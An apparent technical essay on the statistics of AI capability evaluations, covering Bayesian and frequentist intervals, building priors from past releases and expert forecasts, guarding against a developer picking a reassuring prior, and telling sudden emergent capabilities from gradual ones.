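The package's advantage should appear on tasks with few questions, but the prior also matters much more there. The worked analyses use a prior under which related benchmarks or domains differ by only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or 2.5 points for scores near 50%. Claude's coding and reasoning scores, 47% and 84%, were 1.8 apart on that scale, and the data overrode the prior only because there were so many questions. If a version instead gets 4 of 20 questions right on one task, while the group average is 50%, the model's best estimate for that task is about 49% with a spread between tasks of 0.1, and 45% with a spread of 0.2.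 An exact test of 4 out of 20 against a rate of 50% gives a p-value of 0.01. Estimates from so little data may be stable, but mainly because they come from the other tasks and the prior.

### Intervals that overlap

Luettgau and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two models by their 95% intervals. The rule treats the models as different if the intervals don't overlap and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If the intervals overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for models that answer each question several times, also declares a difference only when the intervals don't overlap.

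This rule misses real changes. In the 500-question table, the separate credible intervals are about 60% to 68% for the old version and 64% to 72% for the new one. They overlap, even though the paired analysis gives a 98.7% probability that the new version is better.

The rule for equivalence is worse, because having less data on one version can make the two count as equivalent. Suppose the developer tests the old version on all 500 questions but the new one on 20, and the new version gets 14 right. Its interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which contains the old version's whole interval, so the two count as equivalent even though the probability that their true scores are within a point of each other is only about 7%. Calculating the posterior for the difference avoids both problems.

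### A mixed model for 22 models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a related method, the generalized linear mixed model. This method gives each question a difficulty and treats those difficulties as draws from a common distribution. According to NIST's summary, the report applies it to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks.

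They estimate a model's accuracy both on a benchmark's fixed questions and on the wider set of similar questions, and find that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider set. The simple average of all the questions had the widest confidence intervals, averaging repeated answers narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions being right.

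The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table task than on the argument task, but their performance varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore make a comparison on the table task more precise, while repeating the existing questions would help more on the argument task.

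On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimated difficulty. Keller and colleagues suggest either that different questions are hard for models and people or that the labels are wrong. This information is useful for choosing questions, but a significance test on two average scores doesn't provide it.

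NIST reports these results with confidence intervals, so an evaluator can use the hierarchical idea without adopting Bayesian methods.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

The best evidence on whether Bayesian methods perform better comes from simulations in which the true score is known. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova drew 100 true scores at random and generated 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true score.

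With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval, based on a normal approximation, contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller datasets. For example, when a model gets all 20 questions on a benchmark right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, gives the same interval because every resample is perfect. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 84% to 99.9% for the same result.

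Bayesian intervals contained the true score about as often as they should at every sample size. So did the Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927 that calculates the standard error from each possible true score rather than from the observed score. In this simple case, evaluators need to avoid the normal approximation, but they don't need Bayesian methods to do so. Bayesian methods did better than the frequentist alternatives in two harder cases, when questions shared a passage and when two models answered the same questions.

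The design of the simulation favored the Bayesian intervals, though. The simulation drew the true scores from a uniform distribution, and the Bayesian analysis assumed a uniform prior. When the prior matches the distribution of true scores, a 95% credible interval contains the true score exactly 95% of the time on average, because the posterior probability that it does so is 95% for every possible dataset.

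Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with other distributions, concentrated around scores of 17%, 50% and 83%, but kept the uniform prior in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals were too wide when there were few questions and improved as the number of questions grew. Overly wide intervals are safer than overly narrow ones, but they reduce the power to detect a change.

They also fixed the true scores at particular values. When two models had the same true score, the Bayesian and ordinary paired intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian method had an advantage only when the scores differed, so it would not help much with false alarms, which happen when nothing has changed.

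The choice of interval for a single score matters most for benchmarks that models have nearly mastered or can barely do. If the true score is 50% and there are 100 questions, direct calculation shows that the ordinary, Wilson and Bayesian intervals all contain it 94.3% of the time. If the true score is 95%, the ordinary interval contains it only 87.7% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the other two.

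An interval with good average coverage can still fail at particular true success rates. If a version fails all 50 of 50 dangerous tasks, the standard two-sided Bayesian interval for its success rate runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. This interval always excludes zero because it cuts off 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so it is always wrong for a version that can't do such tasks at all. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit should cut off 5% at the top instead, which gives 5.7%, almost the same as the 5.8% from the exact frequentist bound.

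*Don't Pass@k* also reports that its Bayesian method ranks models more reliably and with fewer samples than pass@k on recent mathematics competitions. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. It isn't a significance test, so the result doesn't show that Bayesian methods perform better than significance tests.

### Choosing methods by simulation

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a package that chooses a statistical method based on the type and amount of data. Its defaults come from simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The simulation results agree with those of Bowyer and colleagues about the bootstrap, which Arawjo warns against using for intervals on small samples.

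Arawjo nevertheless uses a frequentist framing. He wants researchers to get reliable results without giving up familiar practices, so the package keeps the p-values and standard tests that many researchers and publication venues expect. He also considers mixed models hard to fit to small samples, whereas Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for such samples. The package reports no statistics below 15 items, partly because controlling false positives without losing power was hardest at that size in his simulations.

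The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because some of the intervals that evalstats calls confidence intervals are technically credible intervals. Arawjo kept them because they performed well in simulations, and judges all the methods by frequentist standards such as coverage and false-alarm rates. Bowyer and colleagues also use a frequentist standard when they count how often Bayesian intervals contain the true value.

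Arawjo also found that a Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong results performs worse beyond about 125 questions. If this is Bowyer and colleagues' paired method, the cause may be how it is computed rather than the Bayesian reasoning. Their method draws 10,000 possible pairs of scores and correlations from the prior, then weights each by how well it fits the data. With more questions, fewer draws fit the data well. By a rough calculation for data like the 500-question table, the weighted sample is equivalent to about 20 independent draws at 125 questions and only two or three at 500. The Beta and Dirichlet posteriors for the 80 flips come from exact formulas, so they don't have this problem.

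Arawjo thinks the choice among these methods matters less than whether the scores are right. He considers running any test directly on an AI judge's scores more dangerous than choosing the wrong method. In one of his demonstrations, a judge had "substantial agreement" with human raters, but its scores showed a highly significant difference where none existed. He recommends having people score some of the same answers, using their scores to estimate the judge's bias, and including the correction for that bias and its uncertainty in the test.

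## Where can prior information come from, and when does it mislead?

The 80 flips were enough to outweigh a uniform prior, but an evaluator testing for a rare capability may see only a few successes. A uniform prior treats a 90% success rate on a very hard task as no less likely than a 1% rate, so it isn't neutral in that case. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that priors meant to express general uncertainty can favor values known to be unlikely, and that this has a large effect on the estimate when there is little data.

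Evaluators usually know something about a new version before they test it, and they can build a prior from that instead.

### The record of past releases

Suppose a developer's earlier releases gained 1.5 points on average on the 500-question benchmark, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Part of that spread is sampling error. If each gain had a standard error of 1.78 points, the true gains have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.78²), or about 1.8 points. The prior for the next gain is then a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.8.

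The standard error of the new version's observed four-point gain is about equal to the prior's standard deviation. The estimate is therefore 2.7 points, roughly halfway between the prior mean of 1.5 and the observed gain, with a 95% credible interval from 0.3 to 5.2.

This prior is reasonable for a routine update but a poor guide to a release with a new architecture or ten times the training compute. A developer with only five or six past releases should also widen it, because the spread of gains can be estimated only roughly from so few.

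### Old trials at a discount

An evaluator can also combine the old version's results with the new version's, as drug companies sometimes do with successive trials. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, used a Bayesian model to combine their phase 3 trial with an earlier phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

Suppose the old version of a model failed all 100 trials of a dangerous task, and the new one passes 3 of 50. The power prior, which *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* credits to Ibrahim and Chen, lets the evaluator count the old trials at a discount:

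prior for the new version ∝ (likelihood of the old data)ᵃ × initial prior

The weight *a* runs from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which treats them like new data. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes this as including only a fraction *a* of the old cases. With a uniform initial prior and *a* = 0.1, 100 old failures count as ten, so the prior is Beta(1, 11). Adding the new version's three passes and 47 failures gives a posterior of Beta(4, 58), with a mean of 4/62, or 6.5%.

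| Weight on the old trials | Old failures counted | Posterior mean | Probability that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 2.6% | 5% |
| Half | 50 | 3.9% | 25% |
| One tenth | 10 | 6.5% | 64% |
| None (flat prior) | 0 | 7.7% | 75% |

If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any version with a success rate above 5%, the weight given to the prior data largely determines whether those safeguards are required. Full weight treats all 150 trials as trials of one unchanged model. It therefore assumes that the model didn't change, which is what the evaluator is trying to test, even though it appears to be the most thorough use of the evidence.

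*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* borrows from an earlier trial in this way and gives two reasons to down-weight the old data. A very large old dataset can overwhelm a small new one, and the two may come from different procedures or samples. Both reasons apply to AI evaluations, since a developer may have thousands of old results from a different harness.

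The main criticism of the power prior is that nobody knows how to choose the weight. One response is to report results for several weights. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* repeats its analysis with old data at different levels of discount, including none, much as the table does. Another response is to give the weight its own prior and update it with the data. In the example, if every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the data lower the average weight only from 50% to 39%, and the estimated success rate is 4.8%. The weight changes little because one pair of versions is too little data to estimate how similar versions are. A developer with many past pairs could estimate the weight from those, preferably before looking at the results for the dangerous task.

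### Trends and related benchmarks

When a developer has trained many models, an evaluator can fit a curve to the models' scores against training compute or release date and extend it to the new version. The prior should be the prediction interval for a single new model, which is wider than the confidence interval for the curve because individual models' scores scatter around the curve.

Extrapolation has a decent record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). On the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

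A trend can also shift when the measurements behind it change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for an AI system that companies would choose to keep over all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The reasons included METR's switch to a new version of its time-horizon measure and results for three new models. A smooth curve also gives almost no probability to a sudden jump, even when one is coming.

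Scores on related benchmarks can also supply a prior. METR notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, so an evaluator can predict a score on an expensive benchmark from a cheap one. If the two benchmarks have a correlation of r across past models, the standard deviation of the prediction error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of scores on the expensive benchmark. At a correlation of 0.9, it is still 44% as large.

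The prediction can be badly wrong when the tasks differ in kind. Suppose an evaluator had used the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks, with its narrow interval, as the prior for Active Site's laboratory trial. By a rough calculation, the posterior odds ratio for laboratory work would be about 3.5, even though the trial's own estimate was in the opposite direction, because the prior would have almost completely outweighed the trial data.

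### What the developer changed

Knowing how a developer made a version can narrow the prior, just as knowing how people make dice helped Jaynes. Compression removes information from a model, so the compressed copy should not gain a skill. Of the 12 compressed copies in the table from Kübler and colleagues, 11 scored lower than their originals, nine of them by less than a point. But the copy with the apparent software bug lost 39 points. A sensible prior for the next copy puts most of its probability on a small loss, some on a large loss, and very little on a gain.

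New training data can add a skill, so the prior for related tasks should shift upward and widen. If a developer has trained a model further on chemistry papers, a ten-point gain is believable in chemistry but not in translation. The FDA describes a similar judgment about type 2 diabetes, where reviewers let a trial with children use adult data because the disease works in much the same way in both groups.

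Such knowledge is usually more reliable about the direction of a change than its size. Even the direction of a score change can be wrong. For example, a compressed copy of a model might score higher on dangerous tasks without having learned anything, if compression made it less likely to refuse.

### Experts who expected too much

To turn expert forecasts into a prior, an evaluator can ask each expert for a median and a range, fit a distribution to each set of answers, and average the distributions. The variance of the result is

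average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

A prior built from expert forecasts needs to include each expert's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between experts, but surveys often report only the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts about AI, so a prior based on disagreement alone would have a standard deviation about 30% too small.

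Forecasts can also be wrong on average. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, 77 people predicted what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts. The table adds the rates that the trial's designers had assumed:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
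|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest to the observed rates, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

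How far off the uplift forecasts were depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The forecasters' overall medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, but the trial's 95% interval for the difference extends only to about seven. The medians also imply a 2.25-fold increase, which the trial was too small to rule out. The forecasters did clearly overestimate how many novices would succeed with models.

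After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the group with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and the middle half of their forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. A prior based on that range would be dangerously narrow, because the rate they had just seen, 4 of 77, has a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, and newer models add further uncertainty. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

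This kind of overestimate is common. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts for 100 projects and found that people overestimate treatment effects on average, although the average forecast still predicts well which effects will be larger. Field expertise didn't improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate. An evaluator should therefore shrink a forecast uplift toward zero and shouldn't give confident experts extra weight.

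### Experts who expected too little

On benchmarks, experts have often made the opposite mistake. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave these probabilities to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
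| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Here the superforecasters did worse than the experts, the reverse of their ranking on the Active Site trial.

Even in biology, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025.

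In a more recent example, an expert forecast of a record benchmark score was wrong, but the size of the error in true capability is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model with a true rate of 14% would get at least five about one time in 20, and the record is the best score among many models, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

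In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was still below both medians, but most of the growth forecast for the year had already happened.

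Forecast errors don't all go in the same direction, even on benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI revenue. One forecaster, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that her own benchmark forecasts for that year had been somewhat too high.

Most of these cases fit a rough pattern in which forecasters underestimate how well models do when tested alone and overestimate how much models help people in a laboratory. The evidence for the overestimate comes mainly from one trial. The pattern justifies widening a prior from experts in both directions, but probably not applying a fixed correction.

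### Leaving room for a jump

Prior-data conflict occurs when the observed data would be surprising if the prior were right. The FDA recommends simulating its effects before a trial begins. Once the data are in, an evaluator can check for conflict by calculating the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

With the 100 old failures at full weight, the prior gives three or more passes in 50 trials a probability of

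(50 × 49 × 48) / (151 × 150 × 149) = 3.5%

At one-tenth weight, the probability is 54%. The data are evidence against using full weight but are unsurprising under the discounted prior. A one-sided exact test comparing 3 in 50 with 0 in 100 gives a p-value of 0.036, almost the same as the probability at full weight, because evidence that the versions differ is also evidence against pooling their results.

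This check can miss a real conflict. If the new version had passed two trials instead of three, the probability would be 11%, which few people would find alarming. Giving the prior information full weight would then produce an estimate of 2.0%, compared with 5.8% from a flat prior.

A mixture prior adjusts automatically when new data conflict with the prior information. Suppose the evaluator puts 80% of the prior probability on continuity (the full-weight prior) and 20% on a jump, with every new success rate equally likely. If the new version passes 10 of 50 trials, the full-weight prior alone gives an estimate of only 7.2%. The mixture gives 21%, because ten passes are about 3,300 times more probable under the jump hypothesis than under continuity.

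The mixture helps much less with the three passes in the example, where its estimate is 3.5%. The jump hypothesis spreads its probability over rates as high as 100%, so exactly three passes are slightly less likely under it than under continuity. If the evaluator represents a jump by the one-tenth-weight prior, which puts more weight on low rates, the estimate rises to 4.6%. An evaluator worried about small jumps in a dangerous skill needs to include them explicitly in the prior.

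Heavy-tailed priors also allow for results far from what the prior information suggests. A normal prior shrinks an extreme result toward its mean by the same proportion as a mild one. A prior with heavier tails, such as a Student's t-distribution, has little influence when the data are precise and far from its center. Lowering the weight in a power prior has a related effect. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* notes that a smaller weight gives the prior heavier tails.

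### Could a developer choose a reassuring prior?

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a prior that makes danger look unlikely. Drug companies have a similar incentive, and the FDA asks them to specify the full prior in the trial's protocol, justify it, and show how the trial would perform with it. A prior fixed in advance can still be biased, but the developer can't adjust it after seeing an unwelcome result to offset that result.

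The performance calculation exposes a prior that is too reassuring. Suppose the developer will add safeguards if the posterior probability of a success rate above 5% is more than one half. Before anyone runs the 50 trials, an evaluator can calculate what this rule would do with each prior:

| Weight on the 100 old failures | Passes needed to trigger safeguards | Chance of triggering if the true rate is 10% | Chance if it is 1% |
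|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 | 23% | almost none |
| One tenth | 3 | 89% | 1.4% |
| None | 2 | 97% | 9% |

Giving the old results full weight would cause the evaluation to miss a version at twice the threshold about 75% of the time. A reviewer can reject the plan because of that miss rate, without knowing the developer's motives.

Reporting results under two opposed priors also limits the developer's freedom. The FDA describes skeptical priors, which express doubt about large effects, and enthusiastic priors, which contain some positive belief. For a dangerous skill, an evaluator can pair a skeptical prior, which favors little or no ability, with an alarmed prior, which favors high ability. If the skeptic uses the full-weight prior and the alarmed evaluator uses Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 10%, their estimates after 3 passes in 50 trials are 2.6% and 7.1%. These fall on opposite sides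 of the 5% threshold, so 50 trials are too few for the two to agree on whether the pass rate exceeds it. After 30 passes in 500, both estimates would be above the threshold, at 5.1% and 6.2%.

Readers who distrust both priors can calculate how much weight the old results would need to support the conclusion. With 3 passes in 50, the probability that the success rate is above 5% is less than 10% only if the 100 old failures get a weight of at least 81%. A developer who claims that the new version is below the threshold then has to justify giving that much weight to results from a different model.

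## How can a sudden new capability be told from a gradual one?

A mixture prior allows for a jump in capability, but a large gain in score doesn't prove that one happened, because the ability may have been growing for some time without the evaluation detecting it. A developer can use smaller models and earlier checkpoints to forecast an ability that grows gradually, but a sudden one may appear between two safety tests.

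### Abilities missing from smaller models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) got almost nothing right on a test of simple arithmetic, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion.

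Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a striking example of an apparently sudden capability. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture. But the next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the training compute, so performance could have climbed steadily between the two sizes.

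### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in capability come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long (words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and an evaluator gives credit only if all 20 are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. The last column of the table shows what a test of 100 questions might miss.

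| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Chance of no right answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 73% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 31% |
| 85% | 3.9% | 2% |
| 90% | 12% | almost none |
| 95% | 36% | almost none |

Between 80% and 95% accuracy per token, the score rises from about 1% to 36%. Below 80%, the model improves just as steadily, but successive versions will often score zero on a small test. Even a version with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of no successes in 100 trials.

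An evaluator can check this explanation by varying the length of the answers. With five tokens instead of 20, the same improvement from 80% to 95% raises the score from 33% to 77%, a much more gradual increase. If short answers show the same sudden jump as long ones, the all-or-nothing scoring probably isn't the cause. The evaluator can also score the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can be measured even when the model never gets a whole answer right.

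Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching may make gradual gains look like emergence. On six tasks, they found that larger models gave more probability to the right answers even while accuracy stayed near chance. They considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The smoother measure also didn't let them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

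A jump that comes from the metric can still be dangerous. If a harmful procedure takes 20 correct steps in a row, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 36% matters a great deal to a safety team, even if the accuracy of each step improved smoothly. Schaeffer and his colleagues give a reason to think that someone could have predicted the rise.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on language model checkpoints, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It replaced accuracy with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each option and its true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Accuracy and both continuous measures began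 to improve only when the model's pre-training loss, its average error at predicting text, fell below a certain level.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. The disagreement is partly about how many cases it leaves unexplained. Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledged that some discontinuities could be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

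Researchers often pick out sudden gains with a measure called breakthroughness, which *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) traces to the benchmark BIG-Bench. For a score that rises with size, it is

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / typical step between neighboring sizes

The typical step is the square root of the median squared step. Scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80 give a breakthroughness of 78, because the 78-point rise is divided by a typical step of one point. Scores that rise from 2 to 80 in four equal steps give only 4. Breakthroughness is useful for sorting graphs, but it doesn't account for chance, and each point usually represents a single trained model.

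### The luck of a training run

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how chance in training affects a model's capabilities by training the same model many times. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

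At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned a general method. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the average score rose more smoothly, and so, mostly, did the share of runs that got at least 20% of the sums right. A jump on a graph with one run per size can therefore come from a gradual change in the chance of success.

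Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and the chances that a run learns some skill are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, from smallest to largest. The graph has a 57% chance of showing a single jump, with failures at every size up to some point and successes at every size after it. It has a 41% chance of showing a success before a failure at a larger size, which would look as if the skill had been lost.

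Some of the changes were abrupt even across hundreds of runs. Success at addition became possible quite suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer (a head sets how much each token draws on earlier ones). Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger, so a developer who relies on single runs may overestimate the minimum size.

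The clusters also appeared under a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token in an answer. This suggests that exact matching did not create them by splitting similar models into apparent successes and failures.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near 0%. With 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. For the 10% mixture, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, to confirm that the loss also formed separate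 clusters (p < 0.001).

This experiment is weaker as evidence about knowledge. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a copy that scored near zero hadn't learned to give a valid answer. The split mostly shows which copies had learned the test's format.

A third experiment, on turning English statements into questions, only partly fits the account of gradual change. The average score over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% when the share of training sentences that pointed to the correct grammatical rule reached 10%. Individual runs were still split between success and failure, but the chance of success seems to have changed quickly, at least between the mixtures that the researchers tried.

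### Why more questions don't help

Suppose a developer trains one small model and one large one and gives each 10,000 questions. The small one scores 2% and the large one 85%. A significance test leaves no doubt that these two models differ, but it provides almost no evidence about whether size made the difference, because the developer has only one training run at each size. If a model of either size had a 50% chance of learning the skill, the small one would fail and the large one would succeed a quarter of the time.

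For a claim about the effect of model size, the sample size is the number of training runs. Even if every large model succeeds and every small one fails, three runs at each size give a two-sided p-value of only 0.10 on an exact test. Four runs at each size give 0.03. With ten runs at each size, nine successes among the large models and two among the small ones give 0.005. The formulas for choosing the number of questions don't account for chance variation between training runs.

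Developers can't train a frontier model ten times to see whether each copy gains the same skill. But a release decision depends on whether that particular version has the skill, and developers can settle that by testing it on more questions. The extra questions can't show whether a retrained copy of the same size would also have the skill, or whether a slightly smaller model would lack it.

### A mechanism for abrupt gains

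If models trained the same way turn out so differently, something inside them must differ. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for that difference in Pythia, a family of public models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size.

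One task was to complete a repeated string. The researchers counted a model as having the ability once it gave the correct next token a higher probability than any other. Some of the smaller models never met this criterion. All ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million, although ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

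In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. Over the same interval, some attention heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to following a recognizable pattern. For example, one head learned to attend to the previous token, and another learned to find the earlier copy of the string. The model needed both to complete the repetition.

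To test whether these patterns caused the gain, the researchers took the checkpoint just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after the jump. They left the rest of the model unchanged. This recovered most of the gain. They found similar results on three other tasks, such as continuing a numbered list.

The researchers also trained models on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. On one of these tasks, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the relevant information was spread through a very long input. When the researchers pushed the attention toward the correct pattern, the models started learning almost immediately. Longer inputs made the initial plateau longer, but more complicated rules mostly didn't.

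The evidence that attention was the bottleneck is good for these tasks, though the Pythia experiments have some weaknesses. The researchers chose the 16 heads that had the largest effect on the prompt they were testing, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible. The choice wasn't arbitrary, because in the 410-million-parameter models the heads chosen for different prompts of the copying task overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, but in one seed the overlap was only 7%. A plot of raw probability can also hide early progress, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is too small to see. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so it isn't clear that a skill such as planning a cyberattack would arise in the same way.

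### What a mechanism tells an analyst to look for

An analyst who knows what mechanism could produce a gain can check for it separately from the score. Suppose a new checkpoint suddenly becomes good at using information from earlier in a long document. If it has learned a new attention pattern, the pattern should appear at about the same time as the gain, and copying it into the previous checkpoint should give that checkpoint the skill. The gain should also come earlier in training on short documents than on long ones. We wouldn't expect any of these results if the gain came from leaked test answers or a better harness.

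Whether a capability appears suddenly depends partly on the spacing between checkpoints. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, about 0.7% of the training run, so "abrupt" in this study means within that interval. A developer who keeps only ten checkpoints could see a similar jump from an ability that grew over a tenth of the run. More frequent checkpoints are most useful while the model seems stuck, because a plateau may end suddenly. In larger models, the search should start earlier.

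An average can also make sudden changes look gradual. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt at a time because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different points in training. If 500 questions each go from wrong to right in a single step but at scattered times, the benchmark score will rise smoothly. The analyst needs to track individual questions across checkpoints and sample enough answers to each to tell a lasting change from luck.

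This method is more useful for explaining a jump than for predicting one. The researchers took the new attention patterns from the checkpoint that already had the ability, so a developer couldn't have run the same experiment before the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as an open question which changes in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Testing for a break in a trend

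Often an analyst has only a series of scores over time and wants to know whether progress changed pace. Changepoint analysis compares a curve without a break to one that has a break. The simplest version compares these two:

score = a + bt

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time, T is the date of the break, and c is the change in slope at that date. For each possible T, the analyst fits the second curve by least squares and keeps the date with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS).

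The curve with a break will always fit at least as well, since setting c to zero turns it into a straight line. Two common measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, therefore add a penalty for each of the k parameters:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

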